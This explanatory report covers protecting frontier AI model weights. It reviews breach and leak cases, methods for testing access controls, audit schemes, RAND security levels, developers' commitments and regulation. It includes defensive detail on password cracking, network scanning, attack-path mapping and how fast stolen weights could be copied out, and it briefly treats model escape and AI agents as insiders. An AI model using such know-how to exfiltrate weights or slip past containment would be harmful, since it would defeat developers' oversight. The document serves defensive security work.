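Ding's lawyers argued that a large number of Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury didn't accept this as a defence against the theft charge. If the lawyers were right, though, Google could have reduced the number of people able to take the documents. Google did have some limits, since Ding was blocked from opening several documents two days after he resigned. But limiting him to what his job required would still have left him a lot to take, because he worked on the chips and systems that many of the stolen files described.

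The case involved documents rather than weights, and some of the best protections for weights would not have caught it. If each of the 14,000 pages took up 100 kilobytes, the total was 1.4 gigabytes, or 0.14 per cent of a one-terabyte model. Spread over more than a year, that is well under the one gigabyte a month that RAND suggests for an approved researcher. A limit on outgoing data that prevents someone from copying a large model can still let through the documents that explain how to train one.

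### Weights that left with the developer's consent

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the public forum 4chan. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model to Hugging Face that turned out to come from Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

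The developers' passwords and permissions had little effect on either leak, because legitimate recipients already had the files. Mensch said the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a copy's source. A watermark may discourage a recipient who knows about it from leaking the files, but it can't disable them once they leak.

People who use a model only through an API have no weight files to leak. The Mythos case shows that they may share their access, but the developer can withdraw it. If a customer needs its own copy, the developer has to settle in advance how the customer stores it and which of the customer's employees can read the files.

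In both arrangements, a leak becomes more likely as more people get access. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access to Mythos, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. Suppose 2,000 people have access and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing that access. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. With 200 people, it is about 18 per cent. Nobody knows the real chance per person, but a developer can control how many people get access.

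### Comparing the cases

The last column of the table gives a judgement about the route the intruder or leaker took, based on public information. "SL2" here means the measures on passwords, second factors, guest accounts, guest networks and access tools, including those carried over from SL1.

| Case | Way in | Credential used | Excess permission | How it was noticed | Would SL2 have stopped it? |
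|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Password spray | Password of an old test account | Test application with access to the corporate environment | Microsoft's review of its logs | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Not public | Not public | Unknown | Not public | Unknown |
| Google (Ding), 2022–23 | An employee's ordinary access | His own login | Disputed | Partly by Google, then by an outside tip | No |
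| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Someone published a copy shared with researchers | None needed | None under Meta's terms; recipients held the whole file | Public download link | No |
| Mistral, 2024 | A customer's employee published a copy | None needed | Unknown; the employee could copy the whole file | Public upload | No |
| Mercor, reported 2026 | Compromised open-source tool | Not public | Unknown | Not public | Probably not, but it might have limited the loss |
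| Anthropic's Mythos, 2026 | Contractor's login and a guessed location | A valid login | The login apparently worked for a model outside the contractor's task | A report by Bloomberg, as far as is known | Probably |

The SL2 controls address the Microsoft intrusion most directly. They also apply to the break-in through a neighbour's Wi-Fi that Volexity investigated and to the Microsoft storage link that exposed 38 terabytes. In each case, outsiders could get further than the company intended because a login lacked a second factor or a permission was far too broad.

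Ding and the people who leaked the LLaMA and Mistral weights already had access to what they took or published. Identity checks can't stop such people, and RAND's measures against insiders start only at SL3. The Mythos case is only partly like these, because the contractor's worker was allowed to log in but apparently not to use that model.

The access management tool would have helped more than any other single SL2 measure. It could have exposed the test application's permissions at Microsoft and the contractor's access to Mythos, and it might have narrowed what Ding could read. As far as anyone can tell, a better password would have changed the outcome only at Microsoft. None of the seven cases in the table involved a guest network, although the intruders in the Volexity case used one to return.

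### What case reports leave out

Companies can report only the breaches they notice, and they don't report all of those. The public learned of the OpenAI intrusion more than a year after the company told its staff. If companies noticed a quarter of all breaches and disclosed half of those, seven public cases would mean 56 breaches in total. Both fractions are invented, and there is no good way to measure the fraction that companies notice, because nobody can count the breaches that go unnoticed.

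The cases that become public are also unusual. Ding advertised his experience with Google's systems on stage, a person with knowledge of the Mythos group spoke to a journalist, and the LLaMA and Mistral weights appeared on public websites. A spy who copies a model and uses it privately does none of these things. In none of the seven cases did an outsider use a stolen password to copy a developer's weights. That may mean either that weights are harder to reach than email and documents or that thieves who succeed keep quiet.

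Attacks that a control stopped are also missing. Microsoft found that Midnight Blizzard was targeting other organisations too. If one of them had a second factor on every account, a guessed password may have led only to a failed login that nobody wrote about. A collection of breaches therefore includes many cases where passwords and second factors failed and almost none where they worked, which makes these controls look worse than they are.

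Breaches alone also don't show how risky each route is. If attackers tried password spraying 10,000 times and bribing contractors four times, and each method succeeded twice, the reports would contain two cases of each, even though spraying worked once in 5,000 attempts and bribery once in two. Comparing the routes requires the number of attempts. Doerfler and colleagues had that number for their study of Google accounts because Google's records included the attackers' failures. RAND's experts had no such records when they scored the routes to model weights.

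## How is it tested whether the controls work?

Microsoft used multifactor authentication, but not on the old test account whose password Midnight Blizzard guessed. It would still have passed a check that covered only whether it had the control. For any control, it helps to ask separately whether the company has it, whether it operates everywhere it should, and whether it reduces break-ins. A company can answer the first two questions by inspecting its own systems. The third is much harder to answer, because a company that knows of no break-ins may have been lucky or may not have noticed them.

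### Examining, interviewing and testing

NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and a companion guide, SP 800-53A, on how to assess each one. The guide splits each control into statements that are true or false, such as "the company disables expired accounts". To decide whether a statement is satisfied, the assessor can examine policies, settings and logs, interview the people who run the control, or test the system by triggering an action and comparing the result with what should happen.

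Document reviews, interviews and technical tests can produce different findings about the same guest account. The written policy may set a 90-day limit on guest access. In an interview, the administrator may admit to extending the date for anyone who asks. A test login with an expired account may succeed because one file server never received the change. The test gives the best evidence of what the system does today, while the interview helps the assessor understand why it does so and whether that will continue.

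The assessor also decides how deeply to look and how many accounts or machines to cover. For access controls, software can check every account with little effort, which matters because an attacker may need only one exception. MITRE's *SAFE-AI* builds on the same NIST standards and adds threats specific to AI, so that assessors don't treat an AI system like an ordinary database.

### Five tests a company can run on itself

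A company can test its password rules by trying to crack its own password hashes. The security team copies the hashes to a machine with no network connection and runs the cracking software an attacker would use, starting with leaked passwords and the names of the company and its products. It records which accounts it cracked but not the passwords, makes their owners choose new passwords and destroys the copy. If it cracks 240 of 3,000 accounts (8 per cent) in a day, it should first check how many of the 240 belong to administrators.

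If the team cracks few passwords, the test may only have been too short. If slow hashing limits the team to a million guesses a second, it can make about 86 billion a day. Because each hash has its own salt, the team has to divide these guesses among 3,000 accounts, which gives each about 29 million. An attacker who wants one administrator's password can use all 86 billion on that account. Privileged accounts therefore need a separate, longer test.

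To check that second factors are required, the team lists every account that can log in with a password alone. The sign-on service can list only the accounts registered with it, so the team should compare its list with other records, such as file servers' login logs and cloud bills.

Comparing the directory with the servers' logs gives a rough estimate of how many accounts are missing from the directory. Suppose the directory contains 950 accounts and the logs show 400, of which 380 are also in the directory. The directory therefore contains 95 per cent of the accounts in the logs, which suggests that there are about 1,000 accounts in total (950 ÷ 0.95) and that 50 are missing from the directory. Only 20 of those 50 appear in the logs. The real number missing is probably higher than 50, because forgotten accounts that nobody uses don't appear in the logs either.

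The team should then try to log in to every service with only a test account's password. Organization A, the victim in Volexity's investigation, would have failed this test because its staff Wi-Fi required no second factor.

A common measure is the share of permissions that nobody has used for, say, 90 days. A company-wide figure is not very informative, since a thousand unused permissions for meeting-room calendars matter less than one for the weights. A more useful measure compares how many accounts can read a particular model's weights, including by indirect routes, with how many did so in the last 90 days. If 180 can and 22 did, the owner of the weights can ask whether the other 158 still need access. The company can also measure how long people keep their old permissions after they leave or change teams, where the slowest case matters more than the average.

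The team has to search for live guest accounts in both the cloud directory and individual machines. In the directory, it looks for guest accounts that lack an expiry date or an employee responsible for them. On the office network, a scanner tries the built-in guest login on every machine that shares files. The team should also create its own guest account and try to use it to invite another guest, create a subscription and open the weights storage, all of which should fail.

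To test whether the guest network is separate, a tester connects a laptop to the guest Wi-Fi, and then to a socket in a meeting room, and tries to reach every internal address. Only services meant for visitors should respond. Each address has many ports, which are numbered entry points for different services. Trying 1,000 ports on each of 2,000 addresses takes two million attempts, or under six hours at 100 a second.

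This scan can miss a machine connected to both networks, because the machine may answer only at its guest address. The team should also check the device inventory for machines with more than one active connection. The scan also doesn't reveal the Wi-Fi interception that Zhou and colleagues demonstrated. A small device left on the guest network can repeat the scan every night and detect a firewall exception soon after somebody adds it.

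### Testing a whole attack

Each of these tests covers one control, but attackers combine weaknesses. Attack-path mapping software extends the search for indirect permissions to machines. It draws a link wherever control of one thing gives control of another. For example, an engineer's account can log in to a server whose memory contains an administrator's session, and the administrator can change the rules on the weights storage. The software then looks for chains of links from ordinary laptops to the weights. If 300 laptops have such a chain and 280 of the chains run through the same build server, the company should secure that server first and then run the search again.

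In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into an agreed set of systems for a fixed time, often a week or two, and report the weaknesses they find. They can check whether a route on the map works, and they may find flaws the map doesn't include.

The testers in a red-team exercise get a goal rather than a list of systems to test. The company might store a dummy file of random numbers, as large as a real model, next to the weights and tell the team to copy it out. Only a few managers know about the exercise, so the company also learns how long its security staff take to notice and how much data has left by then.

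| Method | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-path mapping | Chains of permissions across thousands of accounts | Unknown software flaws, and people who can be tricked |
| Penetration test | Proof that a weakness can be exploited | Systems outside the agreement, and slow attacks |
| Red-team exercise | A whole attack, including the company's response | Routes the team didn't need or didn't try |

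A red-team exercise can prove that a weakness exists, but if it fails, it is much weaker evidence that the controls work. Even if ten independent exercises all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, because at that rate ten failures in a row would happen about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). After three failures, it could be as high as 63 per cent.

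The size of the team matters too. Four people put in 24 person-weeks over six weeks, while RAND's OC4 attacker has 100 people for a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks. That attacker can also bribe employees or break into neighbouring companies, which a hired team can't lawfully do. If the hired team fails to break in, the result may therefore support a claim to SL2, but it is weak evidence for SL4. The exercise is still worth doing. In 2024, RAND listed outside red-teaming among the measures leading AI developers should take first, and noted that none of these measures was in wide use.

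### What SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates attest

Customers can rarely test a developer's systems themselves, so they often ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For SOC 2, an independent accounting firm assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to 12 months.

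ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The company has to assess its risks, choose controls and justify leaving out any of the 93 that the standard lists. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

| | SOC 2 Type II report | ISO 27001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What it attests | The controls operated during the period, apart from any exceptions listed | The company's way of managing security meets the standard |
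| What a customer sees | The auditor's tests and their results, usually in confidence | Mainly the scope and the expiry date |
| Who sets the scope | The company | The company |
| What it doesn't attest | That the controls would stop a particular attacker | That each control works on every system |

If the research cluster is outside the scope, a developer could have both documents even though any of its researchers could copy the weights. Auditors also often check only a sample. If 300 people left during the period and three of them kept their access, an auditor who checks 25 of them at random has only a 23 per cent chance of picking at least one of the three, whereas the company's own software could check all 300.

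The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* in June 2026 for audits of companies that develop and distribute models. The guidelines tell auditors to obtain any SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 reports and confirm that their scope included the training environments, data pipelines and deployment systems. Auditors should also check whether the company fixed earlier findings and whether an independent auditor verified the fixes.

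Auditors reviewing model development get an inventory of models and compare it with training logs, model repositories and deployment systems before they choose a sample. The comparison could reveal a model that someone trained outside the official process, whose weights may have no access rules.

The Cloud Security Alliance also wants auditors to check that interfaces use strong authentication and restrict access by role, and to review access logs or replacement policies for stored secrets. Under its guidelines, auditors verify that the company signs weight files and validates them before deployment, which guards against tampering but not copying. Many of the checks only establish that a policy or record exists, and the guidelines leave much to the auditor's judgement.

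### RAND's 262 controls for SL3

RAND's 2024 benchmarks contain measures, such as strong access management tools, that two auditors could easily interpret differently. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, gives auditors more detail. It proposes 262 controls, adapted from SP 800-53, to protect against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible, whereas the 2024 report listed 38 routes of all kinds.

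RAND designed the set so that a company can introduce it in stages within six to 12 months. That is one or two new controls every working day on average, so even 12 months will be demanding for a developer that starts with little in place.

SP 800-53 has one family of controls for access and another for identification and authentication. Together they cover account management, least privilege, dual authorisation, second factors and the handling of passwords and keys. SP 800-53A contains an assessment procedure for each SP 800-53 control, which an assessor can adapt to RAND's version of the control.

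Some of the SL3 measures from 2024 are easy to test directly. To check the ban on persistent access, an assessor can request a one-hour grant for a test account, start copying a dummy file that takes more than an hour to copy, and see whether the copying stops when the grant expires. To check two-person approval, the assessor can try to change sensitive code alone, first through the normal tool, then with a command that forces the change through, and finally by editing the file on the server.

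If each of the 262 controls independently works as intended 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them work on a given day is about 7 per cent. The assessor should therefore expect some failures and check how long they last and whether several of them lie on the same route to the weights.

Outsiders can't check a claim about a developer's security level unless the results of such tests are published. For example, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* places both companies at or just below SL3, citing anonymous sources. A government selection of controls may take longer. NIST (2026) is preparing its own adaptations of SP 800-53 for AI systems and plans to finish them in 2027 if it has the resources.

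### Do companies with these controls have fewer break-ins?

A list of controls that covers every known attack may still perform badly in practice. One study assessed Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic controls, on four imaginary companies. Of 200 real software flaws, 137 could have affected the companies, and the controls at least partly dealt with 98.5 per cent of these 137. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, expect the real figure to be well below that. The study assumed that companies install updates promptly, which they often don't, and it picked the flaws at random, whereas attackers choose flaws that give them the most for their effort.

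Woods and Seymour therefore reviewed only studies of real systems exposed to real attackers. They found 18, 11 from industry and seven from universities, and extracted 128 variables with their measured effects. The studies' methods differed too much to average the effects, so they looked for controls that ranked high in several studies. Reducing the number of exposed systems and services came first, and installing updates quickly came second.

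The evidence on passwords and permissions is thin because many researchers scan companies from outside and can't see internal controls. Woods and Seymour conclude that password policies and access control moderately reduce incidents. They cite a survey in which six basic measures, including a strong password policy and two-factor authentication, reduced the share of firms that reported an attack from 80 to 42 per cent. The survey doesn't report how much each measure contributed.

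Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) compares incident rates among organisations with and without individual controls. The insurance broker matched organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with its records of claims and reported incidents in the United States between November 2020 and November 2021. In that year, 9.6 per cent of the organisations had an incident. For each control, the analysts divided the incident rate among organisations without it by the rate among those with it, so a ratio of 2 means that organisations without the control had incidents twice as often.

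| Control | Organisations that had it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings on machines ("hardening") | 96% | 5.58 |
| Managed administrator rights on employees' computers | 35% | 2.92 |
| High-severity flaws fixed within a week | 24% | 2.19 |
| Phishing exercises at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 |
| Multifactor authentication for all three uses below | Not given | 1.44 |
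| For remote logins | Not given | 1.25 |
| For administrators | Not given | 0.85 |
| For the most sensitive data and systems | Not given | 0.84 |

The most encouraging result for least privilege is that organisations that managed administrator rights on employees' computers had about 66 per cent fewer incidents (a ratio of 2.92). Organisations with multifactor authentication for all three uses had about 31 per cent fewer, far below the 99 per cent reduction that Meyer and colleagues estimated for individual Microsoft accounts.

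The two figures for second factors are compatible. If 31 per cent of incidents start with a stolen password, a second factor that stops 99 per cent of those attacks prevents about 31 per cent of all incidents, because it does not stop the other incidents. Woods and Seymour suggest that the difference could also arise because companies apply second factors inconsistently or because Marsh McLennan works with large organisations that attract more capable attackers.

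### Why the ratios are hard to interpret

A ratio below 1 means that organisations with the control had more incidents. Asking administrators for a second factor seems unlikely to cause break-ins. Perhaps organisations that attackers target more often are also more likely to adopt the control. This would be confounding, in which some other difference between the groups affects the result. Marsh McLennan did not adjust for an organisation's size or its other controls, and did not publish the number of organisations or margins of error.

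If the overall incident rate of 9.6 per cent applies to everyone who answered the question on hardening, the top ratio of 5.58 implies rates of about 8 per cent with the control and 45 per cent without it. This result has a related weakness, because only 4 per cent of organisations lacked hardening, and a company that neglects such a common measure probably neglects others too. The figure for administrator rights is more trustworthy in this respect because both groups were large.

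The ratio of 1.76 for phishing exercises corresponds to 43 per cent fewer incidents. The randomised trial by Ho and colleagues, which used a better method, found that training lowered the click rate by only 1.7 percentage points. Clicks and insurance claims are different outcomes, but much of the 43 per cent reduction is probably due to other things that careful companies do.

Woods and Seymour describe a similar case involving ransomware attacks, in which attackers lock a company's data and demand payment. Among the victims, 69 per cent of organisations with multifactor authentication paid, compared with 81 per cent of those without it. Multifactor authentication does not restore lost data, so it was probably a sign of better security overall. An organisation's size also matters. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71 per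 cent of the variation in abuse, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 per cent.

Later data suggest that companies now differ more in the quality of their controls than in whether they have them. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) puts the use of multifactor authentication at 90 to 100 per cent. According to Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), companies with phishing-resistant multifactor authentication were 9 per cent less likely to have a breach than companies with other kinds. Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were 13 per cent less likely to have a serious incident. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) also reports better outcomes for companies that ran red-team tests. These are also correlations, and well-run companies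 are more likely to hold such exercises.

Neither the review nor the insurance data can show how well these controls protect weights from theft by a state. Companies make claims for incidents that they notice and that cost them money, such as ransomware, so the data would probably leave out an unnoticed theft of weights. The samples also consist mainly of ordinary organisations, which mostly face ordinary criminals, and a control that greatly reduces their insurance claims might only briefly delay an intelligence service.

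There are far too few frontier AI developers to measure statistically whether a control prevents theft of weights. To detect a reduction of 31 per cent from a yearly rate of 9.6 per cent, with the usual error limits, a trial would need roughly 1,400 companies with the control and 1,400 without it. Thefts of weights are also presumably much rarer than insurance claims. For this threat, developers have to rely on technical reasoning and tests of their own systems.

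### Does compliance reward paperwork?

Critics of security rules argue that companies learn to satisfy the auditor instead of stopping attackers, so their records can look perfect while weaknesses remain. For example, reviewers may approve access without checking whether it is still needed, or a security team may report that 100 per cent of accounts have a second factor after leaving a forgotten test system off the list.

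The outcome studies give this criticism some support. Woods and Seymour find that how a company runs a control seems to matter more than whether it has one, and they doubt that requiring specific controls will reduce risk. They would rather governments helped with the work itself, as the US government does by paying for public catalogues of software flaws. CACR, a research centre at Indiana University, describes a less drastic response in *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*. When it designed security assessments for Indiana's local governments, it built them around a shorter standard that the governments could manage, rather than applying any existing standard wholesale.

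*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, argues that compliance rules can work if certain conditions are met. It compared seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that a successful regime needs a capable authority, clear requirements, checks on whether companies meet them, and penalties or lost benefits for those that don't. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common. On this view, rules that reward paperwork usually lack proper checks or enforcement.

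The regimes that Mitch and colleagues sketch for AI differ greatly in how they check controls. A government-enforced regime would include in-person inspections, whistleblower protection and penetration tests by the government. The two voluntary regimes, one for companies that sell to the federal government and one run by the industry, would rely on incident reports, regular scans for software flaws and audits by outside assessors. Only the government-enforced regime would have independent testers regularly try to break in, and Mitch and colleagues also expect it to burden developers the most.

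This answers the complaint about paperwork well, but it doesn't show whether compliance prevents break-ins. Mitch and colleagues judge the regimes mainly by how widely companies adopted the required measures, so a regime that spread a useless measure would also count as a success. Rules could provide some of the missing evidence by requiring results from direct tests. For example, an auditor might have to report whether a dummy weight file got out of the company during a test, which the auditor couldn't learn from reading the access policy.

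## Where do AI developers stand, and what must they do?

Developers rarely publish test results for their access controls, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts. One of the fuller accounts is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published in May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for its own set of safeguards. It is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but the two don't cover the same attackers.

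### How Anthropic's employees get access to weights

An Anthropic employee who needs access to model weights has to log in with a hardware key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. An attacker who has taken over one employee's account therefore still needs a colleague to approve the request. Access expires automatically after a limited period.

This approval system is one of more than 100 controls that Anthropic added for ASL-3. More ordinary ones include role-based permissions with least privilege, single sign-on, session time limits and a segmented network. Company laptops run only approved programs, which makes it harder for malicious software to copy a session token. Some changes to the code repositories most important for protecting the weights need additional reviews. Anthropic also uses its model Claude to help review routine changes, which is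 reasonable as long as Claude doesn't replace the second person for sensitive code.

Anthropic calls its limit on data leaving the secured systems preliminary and experimental. It expects the limit to fall over time until a thief would have great difficulty copying a model before somebody notices. How low it must be depends on how quickly the security team reacts. If the team needs a day, total outbound flow must stay below about 93 megabits a second to keep a one-terabyte model from leaving in that time. That is less than 1 per cent of a ten-gigabit connection. If a thief needs only a tenth of the data, as RAND assumes, the limit falls to about nine megabits a second.

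Anthropic's document mentions neither password rules nor guest accounts, and it lists "guest management" only as part of office security. Anthropic may well have rules on both, since it describes only a selection of its controls, but the document doesn't show whether it does.

### Whom ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies, terrorists and state programmes that attack many targets with common methods. It does not cover about ten other groups with state-level resources, or states that specifically target Anthropic.

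Anthropic distinguishes "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, from "sophisticated" ones, who have permanent access or can request it for a limited time. ASL-3 covers only the basic ones, so if 100 employees are allowed to request access, it covers none of them. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is supposed to withstand insiders such as a senior member of the research team. The approval system does hinder a dishonest researcher, who needs a colleague to agree, but Anthropic doesn't claim that this is enough.

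Anthropic reports that outside auditors examined its initial ASL-3 design and suggested important improvements. It also holds a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate, and hires specialists to attack its systems. The published account doesn't include the auditors' findings or the number of attacks that succeeded. In May 2025, Anthropic's planned next steps included reducing the exceptions to its controls and the ways around them, so some of both still existed.

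### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to keep or improve the ASL-3 protections. For the industry, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research.

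Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations on its own, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument against pausing alone, but a less convincing reason to delay stricter access rules, many of which don't require a pause. Some SL4 measures do slow research, though, and a thief who can steal an equally capable model from a competitor gains little from breaking into the better-protected company. The argument is weakest for a developer whose model is clearly ahead, because a thief can't steal an equivalent model elsewhere.

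The policy also determines when outsiders review Anthropic's work. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models and the measures against them. It must have an outside expert review the report only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. Roughly once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that every report came out on time without testing any access controls.

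Anthropic publishes its goals for improving security in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, but removes some details from the public version, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections. This is a legitimate reason, but without those details readers can't check the claims. All full-time employees can see the complete version, so an attacker who steals any of their logins may be able to read it too.

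In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, a measure the SL5 draft proposes for the most sensitive models. After initial discussions in 2026, Anthropic doubted that such networks would be feasible within one or two years, although it thinks powerful AI may arrive in that time. It still planned to finish the first phase of the work.

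The August 2026 risk report describes an access control failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them, but nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, then contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

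This is probably the same incident that Bloomberg reported in April. If so, the contractors had both a login that covered too many models, as the first reports suggested, and a machine credential that they should never have been able to get.

### What the other developers commit to

The large developers describe access to weights in very different levels of detail. The table uses the safety frameworks they published in 2025 and OpenAI's later statements about its agents. None of these documents includes results from external tests of access to weights.

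| Developer | What it commits to or describes | Outside check mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hardware key, reason, second person's approval and time limit for access to weights; least privilege | Audits of the initial design; certificates |
| OpenAI | Least privilege and multifactor authentication; since 2026, fewer standing privileges and stronger isolation for AI agents | Regular outside audits as part of the framework |
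| Google DeepMind | Security in line with RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do | None for the levels |
| Meta | Access only for a core team, or a few experts, if a model crosses a risk threshold | None for these limits |
| xAI | Security sufficient to stop a motivated thief without state backing | None for this claim |

Google DeepMind's approach has the advantage that anyone can look up what RAND expects at each level. But its framework presents the levels as recommendations for the industry, which don't show which measures are already in place. Meta's limit on the number of people with access is easy to understand and would be easy to check, although a "core team" could be large. xAI names the attacker it wants to stop but doesn't explain how access control helps to do so.

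OpenAI's position is harder to summarise because its framework sets rules for employees and systems, whereas most of what it published in 2026 concerns what its own agents can access. The subjects overlap, since an agent with access to the weights is also an insider. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also treats them together, listing the security of model weights among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own models.

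### Estimates from outside

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave the FAR.AI talk mentioned earlier. In *Security*, dated 30 May 2025, she gave her own estimate that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3. She thought some of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, while others seemed to be at a much lower level. She noted that the companies don't publish this information.

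In a newer estimate, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were at SL3 or just below it, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *英媒：Anthropic和OpenAI系统易受中国国家级黑客攻击*. The Financial Times' sources were two people familiar with the matter. Daily Sabah notes that Reuters could not verify the report. The published accounts don't explain who carried out the security assessments behind the estimate, which systems they covered or whether anyone tried to break in.

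One critic, Brianna Rosen, spoke under her own name. She is a former US National Security Council official who now heads research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. She has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's security practices and told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* also reports that Rosen thinks stronger protection would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and access for fewer employees. These measures could slow work on the models.

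The same article contains what may be the most useful evidence, because it is a company's admission of weakness. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and said it believed no leading developer had reached the necessary level. This is consistent with the limits of ASL-3 and gives some support to Rosen, since RAND's SL3 includes insiders. But it doesn't settle whether Anthropic meets the rest of SL3.

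The two estimates are similar although they were made 18 months apart, but the companies may have improved their security in that time. Each security level covers a wide range, so a company can improve without reaching the next one. RAND also published its detailed list of SL3 controls only in August 2026, and a company that looked close to SL3 under the shorter 2024 list may have more gaps under the new one.

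### Scores for safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' framework documents against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54 per cent.

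The researchers place access to weights under "containment measures", which they define as security controls against theft of a model or its escape from the developer's systems. They expect a company to specify in advance which measures it will use at each level of risk, and to keep checking that the measures work. Containment is one part of a category called risk treatment, where the median score was 21 per cent. The overall score also depends on how a company identifies risks, how much risk it accepts and who makes the decisions, so Anthropic's 34 per cent is not a measure of its security alone.

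Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not match what companies do. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company would therefore score badly if it had excellent permission tools but a vague framework, and could score well if it described excellent tools but configured them carelessly. The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, covers more than frameworks, with 33 indicators in six domains. Its overall grades are an even weaker guide to how well companies protect weights, because so many other subjects contribute to them.

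### Why the ratings disagree

Suppose a developer has introduced 249 of RAND's 262 controls for SL3, or 95 per cent. An insider might tell a journalist that the developer is "just below SL3", while a strict assessor could put it at SL2 because it hasn't met the whole benchmark. The assessor has the better argument if the 13 missing controls include two-person approval for changes to sensitive code, and the insider does if they concern paperwork. Someone who scores developers on their published documents will give this one a low mark if its public framework mentions only a few of the 249 controls.

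A developer's security level also depends on which systems are assessed. A developer might protect its main training cluster at SL3 while a contractor's platform, like the one in the API key incident, stays well below that.

The people making the estimates also have different interests. Thiergart's group works on stronger security, and Rosen argues for more government involvement. A developer benefits from appearing secure to its customers, but also from saying that no competitor is doing better. These interests don't make any of them wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to statements that are specific or inconvenient for the speaker, such as Anthropic's admission about insiders, which is both.

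### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring ordinary access controls. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models adequately against cyberattacks. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

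The code's security appendix includes multifactor authentication, strong password enforcement, strong access management tools and the separation of guest networks from the work network. The wording closely follows RAND's lists. For the weights themselves, the appendix calls for limiting access to the people and software that need it and auditing those permissions at least every six months.

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This is sensible, because a company that has replaced passwords with passkeys shouldn't have to bring passwords back. But the code doesn't define a strong password, so a company could formally comply by using composition rules that gave practically no protection in the experiments by Tan and colleagues. Whether the requirement improves security therefore depends largely on how closely the AI Office checks compliance.

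American state laws rely more on public disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering by outsiders or employees, but it doesn't name particular access controls. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach.

| | Duty concerning access to weights | Names access controls? | Who checks |
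|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Introduce security measures and explain them in a framework | Yes, but allows equivalents | The EU's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a plan for securing weights and follow it | No | The attorney general can seek fines |
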